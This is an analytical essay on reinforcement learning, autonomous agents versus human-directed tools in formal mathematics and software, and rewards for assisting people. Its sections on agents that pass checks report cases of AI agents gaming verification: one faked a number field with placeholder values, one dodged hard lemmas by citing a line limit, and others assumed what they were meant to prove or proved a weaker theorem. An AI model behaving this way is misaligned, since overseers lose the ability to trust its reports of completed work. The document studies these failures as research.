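Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Tao give the most careful case for keeping people in charge. They divide work into "blue team" tasks, which create new content, and "red team" tasks, which test it. They consider it fairly safe to let AI criticise what people have made, but they would let it create only as much as the red team, whether people or proof assistants, can verify. Like Ding and colleagues' ranking of checks, this rule allows people to give AI more freedom in mathematics than in other fields, but doesn't require them to.

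Klowden and Tao also expect a division of labour. Deductive proof is easy to check automatically, so RL can improve it. Other parts of mathematics are harder to measure, such as the reasons for pursuing a question, the intuition behind a strategy and the explanation of why a result is true. Klowden and Tao think these are less suited to RL, and that mathematicians may give them more attention as machines take over the proofs. Premises 1 and 2b, applied within a single field, imply the same division, with machines doing the checkable steps and people still deciding which steps are worth taking.

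In their March paper, they wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a completely autonomous AI, a claim that has aged badly. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has since said that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within this year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. If that is right, a mathematician who insists on choosing the strategy may soon slow the work down.

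Klowden and Tao's point about understanding has held up better. They noted that AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs contained redundant and inexplicable steps although Lean had verified them, and they worried about papers that are correct and new but teach nobody anything. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

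The disagreement is therefore partly about what mathematicians are for. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always terminates may be satisfied with a verified proof that nobody understands, and an autonomous prover is enough for that. If the aim is for people to understand why a theorem is true, Lean can't measure success, and a system that works alone may produce many proofs without achieving it. Klowden and Tao compare mathematics with chess, where engines have beaten every grandmaster for decades and people still play, using the engines to train and to explore new ideas. But people play chess for the game itself, whereas universities and governments also pay for mathematics because of its results, and they might be content to get those from a machine.

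The evidence so far doesn't show whether agents working alone or tools directed by mathematicians gain more from each improvement in the models. Kimina Prover and MathCoPilot show that a better prover also makes a better tool, so RL doesn't benefit only agents. The impressive results of 2026 come mostly from systems running alone, but those are also the runs that companies publicise and that benchmarks can score. Collins and colleagues measured how much AI helped people but didn't test the AI by itself, and Epoch AI tested the co-mathematician without a mathematician. A proper comparison would give the same model the same open problems with and without an expert directing it, and none of these studies did that.

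## Autonomous agents on work that cannot be checked automatically

According to the objection to premise 2a, RL improves a model where a program can score the results, whether or not the model works alone. If so, an agent should gain much less from RL on work that no program can score. It should do well on the checkable parts of a job and badly on the rest. Most of the evidence fits this prediction, although some of the failures have other explanations.

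### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even in formal mathematics, some work can't be checked automatically. Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement being proved is a correct translation of the original conjecture. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If an agent translates "every" as "some", it can prove the statement with 4 = 2 + 2, and Lean will accept the proof even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

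Translating an English sentence into a formal one is an extreme case of the faithfulness gap. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) contrasts it with programming, where people can at least run the code and see what it does. Nobody can run a similar test to compare an English sentence with a formal one. In a sample of 400 translations by an automatic system, four kinds of error made up 94% of the unfaithful translations that people found. These errors include leaving out a condition and changing the order of "for every" and "there is".

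Such errors are common. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean can read it as a well-formed statement, even if its meaning is wrong. Two language models from different developers then judged whether each compiled translation was faithful. The system that worked as an agent, with access to Lean's feedback, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling, but the judges rejected nearly half of the translations that made up that gain.

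The judges also made mistakes. For six of the systems, a further review confirmed at least 78% of the rejections as real translation errors. For two other models it confirmed only 4 of 54, so the judges were wrong in most of those rejections.

Mohammad and Sheikh's method checks whether a formal statement is faithful to the original by testing what follows from it. For example, the real Goldbach conjecture immediately implies that every even number above a trillion trillion is the sum of two primes, while a version about only some even number does not. On a benchmark that Mohammad and Sheikh built themselves, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a language model acting as judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. These are early results from a workshop paper, and the method misses some errors entirely, but they suggest that faithfulness is partly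 checkable.

A Lean proof can establish the same theorem as a written proof by a different argument. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared them in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found differences. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. Bastounis and his colleagues argue that the Lean proof supports the theorem but does not show that the written argument is correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

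Lean can accept a formalised proof even when the original argument was wrong. In one small example, ChatGPT was given a faulty proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's approval did not confirm the original argument.

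Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. The result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. A mismatch between a paper and its translation matters little to someone who needs only the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemmas still needs a person to check the written version.

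### Agents that pass the checks without doing the work

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. One agent drafts the blueprint, another compares its main theorems with the targets people supplied, others prove single lemmas, and another repairs the blueprint when something goes wrong. The system accepts a change only if it passes seven automatic checks. For example, Lean must compile the file, and every lemma must contribute to a later result, because an agent that has lost track of the goal tends to leave unused lemmas.

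The system proved all seven target theorems from two recent papers in number theory, 258 lemmas and theorems in total, for about $1,070 of computing at list prices. It also found and repaired a gap in one of the published proofs. Harmonic's prover Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

The next attempt was OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof relies on deep results about number fields, which are extensions of the ordinary fractions, and Lean's library contains almost none of these results. The system was not allowed to assume them as axioms. It instead defined a number field as a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values, so the step followed from made-up values rather than from facts about number fields. The step passed all the checks,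 but the developers said it "proves nothing real".

Later steps in the geometry needed real number fields, which the record could not supply, so the run stalled without reaching its target. Lean exposed the problem only because other work depended on the faked step. If that step had come last, no automatic check would have caught it.

An earlier version of the system had failed on one of the two papers it later formalized. After about twelve days it had produced 12,910 lines of Lean with 26 gaps and proved none of the four target theorems. The agent that repaired the blueprint had no access to the original paper, so it invented mathematics that was not in it. Another rule let agents give up on a lemma if they estimated that its proof would exceed a fixed number of lines, and agents cited this limit to avoid difficult lemmas. The developers discovered both problems by reading the agents' records.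 They gave the repairing agent the paper, removed the line limit and started again, and the new version finished in about three days. Zhang and colleagues describe the successful runs as autonomous, which is fair for the runs once they had started, but the system's design depended on people noticing problems that its checks had missed.

The same thing happened in scientific computing, where researchers want proofs that numerical software is accurate. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to translate written proofs about such software into Lean. Without explicit instructions to the contrary, Claude took shortcuts to make the files compile. It assumed inequalities that it was supposed to prove, which makes a theorem much easier to prove but much less useful. Codex could not prove a theorem about functions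 of several variables, so it proved the one-variable version instead. When the researchers reminded it of their instruction that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", it restored the original statement and left the proof blank. They then gave the theorem to Aristotle, which proved it in under twelve minutes.

The hardest case concerned rounding errors. Computers round each sum, so the total error in adding a long list of numbers depends on how many additions each number goes through. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes three stages, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n. The written proof bounds the error for this method. In one attempt, Claude left the number of stages arbitrary and never defined the method of adding. In others, it assumed that suitable input numbers existed instead of using whatever numbers the user supplied. It needed six attempts, with an expert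 reading each one and pointing out the mistakes.

Other tasks went smoothly. Codex formalized two standard approximations in ten minutes and, with no help, proved that two descriptions of a program are equivalent in under five. Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that experts should be responsible for the definitions and theorem statements, and that agents can do most of the detailed proving once these are fixed. Their evidence is a handful of case studies, some of which used Codex at a low reasoning-effort setting, but the pattern matches LeanMarathon's. When someone else had fixed what to prove, Lean's check was enough to ensure that the agent had proved it.

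Theory missing from Lean's library explains part of the trouble. Agents faked the number field and weakened the theorem when they could not find an honest proof, so a stronger prover would have had less reason to do either. The rounding proof is better evidence for the prediction, because most of Claude's errors there were about what the theorem was supposed to mean.

### What agents choose to work on

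In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) tested what agents do when they choose their own next step. They took nine public Lean projects written mainly by people, including the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a combined history of more than 6,000 saved changes. For each change, they restored the project to its state just before, removed access to everything later, and asked an agent to take the next step, so they could compare its choice with the mathematician's. They repeated this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 (in Codex) and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

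| | Human | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified definitions that contained a `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Median characters changed per modified definition | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Definitions removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |
| Edited definitions unconnected to any other in the same change | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |

"Definitions" here include lemmas and theorems. The agents mostly looked for a `sorry`, the marker that a proof is incomplete, and replaced it with a large block of text. People made small, connected changes, often near a gap rather than in it, and deleted far more than the agents did. Agents also tended to work near the basic definitions or the final theorem, and to avoid the densely connected lemmas in the middle, which usually contain a proof's main ideas.

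A mathematician may leave a gap on purpose because the lemma is false as stated, will change, or depends on a result that somebody else is still proving. Many of the gaps that agents filled were of this kind. Between 25% (Codex) and 48% (Claude) of the incomplete definitions they chose later received a new statement. If an agent proves a lemma a week before the mathematicians replace it, the proof is valid but of little use, and Lean cannot detect this.

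This is the clearest evidence that agents left to choose their work will choose the checkable part. But Gyevnár and DeDeo measured which work the agents picked, not whether they did it well, and they don't show that RL caused the preference. The prompt asked only for the next step towards completing the project, and a `sorry` is the one explicit sign of what remains to be done, so a person new to the project might also read the request as asking them to fill one in. The agents might also have seen later versions of these public projects in training, although Gyevnár and DeDeo argue that this would make the agents look more like the mathematicians, so the true difference would be larger.

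### Software that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because a program and a person can judge the same work. In METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none fit to use as it stood. Only four had passed the developers' tests, and the agent had written too few tests of its own for any of them. METR estimated that those four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

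That model is now old and the sample was small. In March 2026 METR published a larger review of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs with tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

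Maintainers' judgements are noisy. METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes they accepted on 34% of the tasks scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

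The maintainers rejected some of the changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is hard for a test to detect. They rejected others for breaking something else or not fixing the reported problem. Better tests could have caught these failures, so part of the 24 points comes from poor tests and only the rest from qualities that are hard to test.

METR notes that its agents had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. It also notes that the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and that newer models might do better. Better instructions might have removed many of the problems, so METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The single attempt matters most for this report, because an agent that revises its work after a maintainer's comments is working with a person's direction.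 METR measured only fully autonomous work, so its results don't show how well the same models would do with that direction.

### Long tasks and poor judgment

The largest claimed difference between checkable and other work comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt considers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimates that the time horizon on these tasks, the length of task that AI completes half the time, is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had previously expected it to be about four times as long. For publicly available models in March 2026, he put the horizon on the easy-to-verify tasks at between a month and several years of human work.

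These estimates are wide and rest partly on trials he ran himself. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take between 3 and 30 person-years, with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low code quality. He doesn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can check the estimate. He also thinks the tasks AI can complete nine times out of ten are much shorter.

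In one of his trials, he asked the agents to improve something in AI research that other people had already optimised heavily. The result was easy to verify, as in the software projects, but the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Easy verification therefore isn't enough when the solution depends on an idea that gradual improvement won't reach.

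Greenblatt also thinks that models have poor judgment in many fields, particularly where RL is difficult, meaning that they often fail to make sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He thinks their judgment is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He ran into this problem when he tried to automate AI safety research projects, where no test suite checks whether a conclusion is good. His agents could complete relatively simple projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but they made bad choices and mistook weak results for good ones. He often compensated by having them work more thoroughly, which produced more low-value work.

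This is one person's experience with the models of early 2026, and he says his setup made a large difference. But it fits the other evidence. The agents in Gyevnár and DeDeo's study chose badly between possible next steps, Claude misjudged what a theorem about rounding was for, and METR's agents wrote code that worked but that maintainers didn't want.

### Progress behind a pass/fail verdict

Agents may be improving steadily at research even if their work is not yet good enough to use. Someone who checks only whether the work is usable will record a failure both when the agent came close and when it fell far short.

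An experiment published in August 2026 shows this for one task. A researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years from GPT-3.5's predecessor to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment on AI debate. In the 2018 experiment, a small neural network identifies a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two programs take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The researcher gave each model three attempts and counted how many of 14 requirements for a correct version each attempt met.

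On a pass-or-fail basis, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and then most succeeded. The number of requirements met rose much more gradually, starting with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 implemented neither the judge nor the game correctly. OpenAI's o1 produced the first real version of the game, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked right but contained subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying program help its opponent. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts worked.

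The list would have been of little use for training in 2023, when no attempt came close. Once models began to get parts of the experiment right, it could be used to tell better attempts from worse ones. This resembles training with rubrics, and it suggests that some work looks uncheckable only because models are still bad at it.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about judgment. It covers a single task, and the original paper had been public for years, so the models may have learned from it. More importantly, the researcher knew what a correct reproduction looked like. Nobody can specify the correct result in advance for a new research idea, because part of the difficulty is finding out whether the idea is any good.

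Premise 3 is a claim about speed, so we would most like to know whether the uncheckable parts improve more slowly than the checkable ones. METR found that maintainers' acceptance of AI-written changes rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automatic pass rate. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best at the time of their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this suggestive evidence at most. Greenblatt also has the impression that judgment lags, so premise 1 has some support here, but no study in this section measures the difference well.

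### Checkable steps and useful tools

Companies have deployed agents on work that cannot be checked automatically, despite the difficulty. Examples include The AI Scientist and the cryptocurrency traders in Anthropic's study, since a month's profit is a poor guide to whether a trading strategy is sound. These deployments count against premise 2a as a description of the market, although releasing a product does not prove that it works.

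The failures also occurred across fields, including formal mathematics, which has the best checker there is. Asking which steps of a job can be checked, as Ding and colleagues do, is therefore better than asking whether the field can be.

An agent that gets better only at checkable steps can still make the person directing it more productive, even if its judgment does not improve. Suppose a job takes ten hours, with seven spent on steps a program can check and three on judgment. If an agent does the checkable steps correctly and almost instantly, the person finishes in about three hours and still makes the important decisions. The saving shrinks if she has to spend an hour understanding what the agent did, or if some steps that seemed checkable involve choices a program cannot check.

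Tools for people may also do badly on work that agents do badly, because an agent and a tool can run on the same model. A person who asks a tool for advice depends on that model's judgment. If a mathematician asks which lemma to work on next, a model that tends to choose marked gaps will probably recommend one. She may recognise the advice as poor and ignore it, but it will still have wasted her time.

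Studies of people using AI have had mixed results. In a study by Collins and colleagues, AI tools helped participants formalize proofs correctly. But in METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI, although the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR thinks this slowdown is a little less surprising given that code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers, and somebody has to bring it up to standard.

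Gyevnár and DeDeo see a possible division of labour, similar to the one Klowden and Tao expect, in which agents fill the tedious gaps and people develop the central lemmas. They also warn that mathematicians who want more help might start to write shorter, more predictable and less connected definitions, because agents are more likely to work on those. Their proofs would then suit the agents better than the people who have to understand them.

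## Reinforcement learning that trains systems to help people

According to Premise 2b, a machine cannot score support for human judgment the way it can score mathematics. If so, tools for people can improve only as a by-product, when developers train a model to solve problems by itself and its users benefit from what it has learned. If the premise is false, developers can use RL to train a model directly to help people. Several groups have tried this, with rewards based on anything from a single keystroke to a finished house in a video game.

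### Two rewards

Let $x$ be a task, $y$ the system's output and $r$ the checker's score. Let $h(x, y)$ be what a person produces for the same task after seeing that output. A developer can then reward the system in two ways:

$$\underbrace{r(x,\,y)}_{\text{answer reward}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,\,h(x,\,y))\,\big]}_{\text{assisted reward}}$$

The answer reward scores the output itself, as in the example of the prime numbers. The assisted reward scores the person's finished work. It is an average (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means expected value) because people use the same output differently.

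Suppose a program crashes when someone gives it an empty list, and ten reviewers look for the bug. One system gives them an accurate report with 40 remarks, one of which names the bug. Another only asks, "What happens if the list is empty?" A checker that looks for a description of the bug gives the report 1 and the question 0. But perhaps only three reviewers find the bug with the report, because most stop reading before they reach it, while eight find it with the question. The assisted reward, which is the share of reviewers who find the bug, is then 0.3 for the report and 0.8 for the question, so it ranks the two systems in the opposite order.

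If two of the ten reviewers would have found the bug without help, the baseline is 0.2, so the report added 0.1 and the question added 0.6. The developer can ignore this baseline during training, because it is the same whatever the system writes, but needs it to tell whether the system helps at all. An output that scores below 0.2 makes the reviewers worse at finding the bug.

| What training needs | Answer reward | Assisted reward |
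|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A large supply | A large supply |
| Checker | For the system's output | For the person's finished work |
| Person | None | Someone to use each output, or a stand-in |
| Trials of each output | One, if the checker is reliable | Several, because people differ |

The same checker can be used to reward a system for doing a task alone or for helping a person do it. A biopsy can show that a diagnosis was right whether it came from a program, a doctor or a doctor with a program's advice. Help with a checkable task is therefore checkable too, as long as the person finishes the work. Where there is no checker, as with much career advice, neither reward works. Rewarding help is harder because it requires a person, who is slow and expensive compared with a program. Most attempts to train helpers try to get the person's response cheaply.

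### Solvers that take no actions

RLVR normally uses the answer reward, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the simplest example. DeepSeek trained this predecessor of R1 with RL, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The model received a question and wrote one response, which a program scored.

R1-Zero took no actions between the question and the answer, so it was a solver, not an agent. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* makes the same distinction and excludes RL that only raises a model's scores on static benchmarks.

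This is further evidence against premise 2a, because one of the best-known uses of RLVR produced a system that answers a question and stops, as a tool does. It is not evidence against premise 2b, because nobody scored what a reader did with the answers. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages, and a reward that depends on the final answer does little to favour written reasoning that a person can follow.

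### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains one of its tools on its users' reactions. The tool, called Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with three numbers: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

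$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing nothing is better whenever the chance is below 25%, so the model learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. Other companies had used a separate filter for this. In 2022 a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a rival product, found that it skipped any suggestion whose predicted score was below 15%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than this illustration and takes the size of a suggestion into account.

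This kind of RL needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The tool handles over 400 million requests a day, so data are plentiful.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor doesn't say what the rates were, but if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 on the same work, still accept about 30, and reject about 49 instead of 70.

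Real people supply the $h$ in this reward with almost no extra effort, because they are using the product anyway. The weakness is that $r$ records only a keypress. A programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or accept one that contains a bug. Jackson and Jain don't report whether programmers worked faster or wrote better code. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers were slower with AI, which shows that people can use a tool without benefiting from it.

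Cursor has since extended the method to its coding agent, Composer. According to the news report *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, the company described in March 2026 how it trains Composer on live interactions with users, with about five hours between versions. User reactions can therefore improve agents as well as tools.

### Critics for human reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model meant to help people find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

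The reward therefore depended on how good a critique looked to someone who already knew where the bug was, which makes it an answer reward with people as the checkers. Because the bugs were inserted, OpenAI could also have used an assisted reward, by giving the critique to a reviewer who didn't know about the bug and scoring whether the reviewer found it. OpenAI used such reviewers only to evaluate the critics, perhaps because they took about 50 minutes per example.

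On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Reviewers who started from the model's comments wrote much more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, with fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the model produced by itself. But these critiques were no more thorough than the model's own. The reviewers mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

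In another test, OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found something that substantially lowered their rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

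McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many of the inserted bugs. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it suggests that RL can greatly improve a system at a task meant to help people. The experiment is now old and covered short pieces of code. It also didn't test whether reviewers with a critic produce better training data, which was the purpose of building one.

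### Simulated users

RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, so a model earns more by answering at once than by asking what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by how the conversation turns out. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and continues the conversation for a few turns. In simplified form, the reward for a reply is the average, over these continuations, of

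$$R_{\text{task}} \;-\; \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length},\, 1) \;+\; R_{\text{judge}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ compares the final result with a reference solution. The middle term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another language model's score, from 0 to 1, for qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. Most of this reward is the assisted reward with a program in place of the person.

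In one case, the simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user also wanted the words in lower case and common words such as "the" removed, and its final code was wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its code passed every test. If only the first reply is scored, neither model gets credit for the task, because one gives a wrong answer and the other gives none. Asking the question scores much higher when the next two or three turns are included.

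Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In simulated conversations, it did 18.5% better on the tasks than the best alternative, but this is a relative gain from a low starting point. For example, the best trained version had 16.5% accuracy on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for a model that was told to ask questions but not trained to.

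They then had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. The participants rated the quality of their own documents, so the study can't show that other readers would have preferred them. The trained model had also learned to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it failed to answer directly in 28% of the clear cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

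In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of the simulated user. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same reward and judges, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's models.

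Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made little difference to real people. In a study of 283 participants, who compared two assistants' replies side by side while writing, people preferred this assistant to the original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator built from real messages to the original 58% of the time.

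The role-playing simulator was too cooperative and orderly. Real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, and an assistant that has only practised with ideal users isn't ready for them. A more capable model does not necessarily imitate people better. Using one to play the user did not produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

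This casts some doubt on CollabLLM, although that system used a different model and a different reward, and its users preferred it. Suh and colleagues also measured preferences, not the quality of what people wrote. In their automatic tests, the better simulator helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics and coding. The assistant apparently learned to deal with users better, but not to solve harder problems.

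### Helping with a goal the system cannot see

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents such a game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees the plan of a house and the assistant does not. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The pair earn a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

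A standard RL method could easily build a house when it was given the plan. When the plan was hidden, most of its early moves were wrong and each wrong move lost a point, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which blocks belong where and what the person will do next, and a search procedure similar to the one in DeepMind's game-playing programs uses those predictions to choose a move.

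Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, so they recorded 18 building sessions by five people, trained a model to imitate them, and gave the model some ability to plan so that it built about as fast as the people did. With this simulated builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the actions the builder needed from 245 to 179.

Real participants then built the same house alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person knocked off one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

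This reward is close to the assisted reward, except that a block counts the same whoever places it. An assistant that knew the plan could earn most of the points by building the house itself, so the person has a role only because the assistant doesn't know the plan. This reward suits someone who just wants a house, but not someone who wants to learn to build one. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried scoring only the assistant's moves, which made the assistant trained with the standard method slightly more active. They warn that an assistant trained this way might stop the person from acting so that it could act instead.

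In Minecraft the goal is an exact grid, so a program can score every move, but few human goals are so exact. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using tests as the goal and hiding some of them from the user, so that the assistant benefits from finding bugs the user would miss. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues the work on assistance games. Its robot keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it after each human action. The robot's inferences depend on the person's whole strategy. If the person would place a block on the left whichever shape they wanted, the robot learns nothing from that move. The running example has only two possible shapes, while goals in ordinary work vary far more.

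### Choosing when to give advice

A system can also learn when and how to show advice that already exists. Offline RL can do this using records of past interactions, without generating new attempts. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 diagnoses in which doctors saw a program's recommendation, only an explanation, or nothing. An algorithm can estimate which kind of help led to correct diagnoses for different types of cases and doctors, then use those estimates to choose the help for the next case.

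*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, used this approach with two rewards, one for the accuracy of people's decisions with AI support and one for how much people improved at the task. People whose support was optimised for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people with any other kind of AI support. The person and AI together could even do better than either alone. Improving people's skills was harder, and support designed to teach succeeded only some of the time.

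The accuracy result is the most direct evidence against premise 2b, because the training data came from real people and the reward was whether they decided correctly. But the system had a much easier job than a chatbot, because it chose among a few kinds of help and did not have to write the advice. Offline RL also learns little about kinds of help that are missing from its training data, so the system could not have produced a better explanation.

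Rewarding accurate decisions can conflict with rewarding learning. A system that always shows the right answer may produce the most accurate decisions today but teach people nothing, causing them to lose their expertise. To reward learning, the trainer has to test people later without the system. Rewarding only assisted performance on today's task can therefore train a system that people become dependent on.

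### Real use as a source of signal

Cursor's tool, the better of the simulated users, and the record of past decisions all depended on data about what real people did. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies lack this kind of data for most tasks. He thinks AI systems that automate AI research would not soon become superhuman at everything else, because they would have too little to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

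Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, but that laboratories can't give them practice in most kinds of work because the internet mostly contains descriptions of the work, not the work itself. For example, Claude can write compelling strategy advice for the game Dominion but isn't much good at playing it. Code is an exception, since a file of code is the work itself. Reed thinks simulation can't fill the gap, because some of the necessary information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until they react to a real product. He concludes that progress outside coding will depend on putting systems to use.

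If Reed is right, premise 2b is partly backwards. Once laboratories have used up the work that a program can score, a product's users become a source of reward that its competitors lack. Tools have some advantage here because a person reacts to them at every step. A doctor who rejects one suggestion and edits the next shows where the system went wrong, while an agent that works alone for a day may get a single complaint at the end. But agents in use also collect reactions, as Composer does, so the argument favours systems that people use over systems in a laboratory more than it favours tools over agents.

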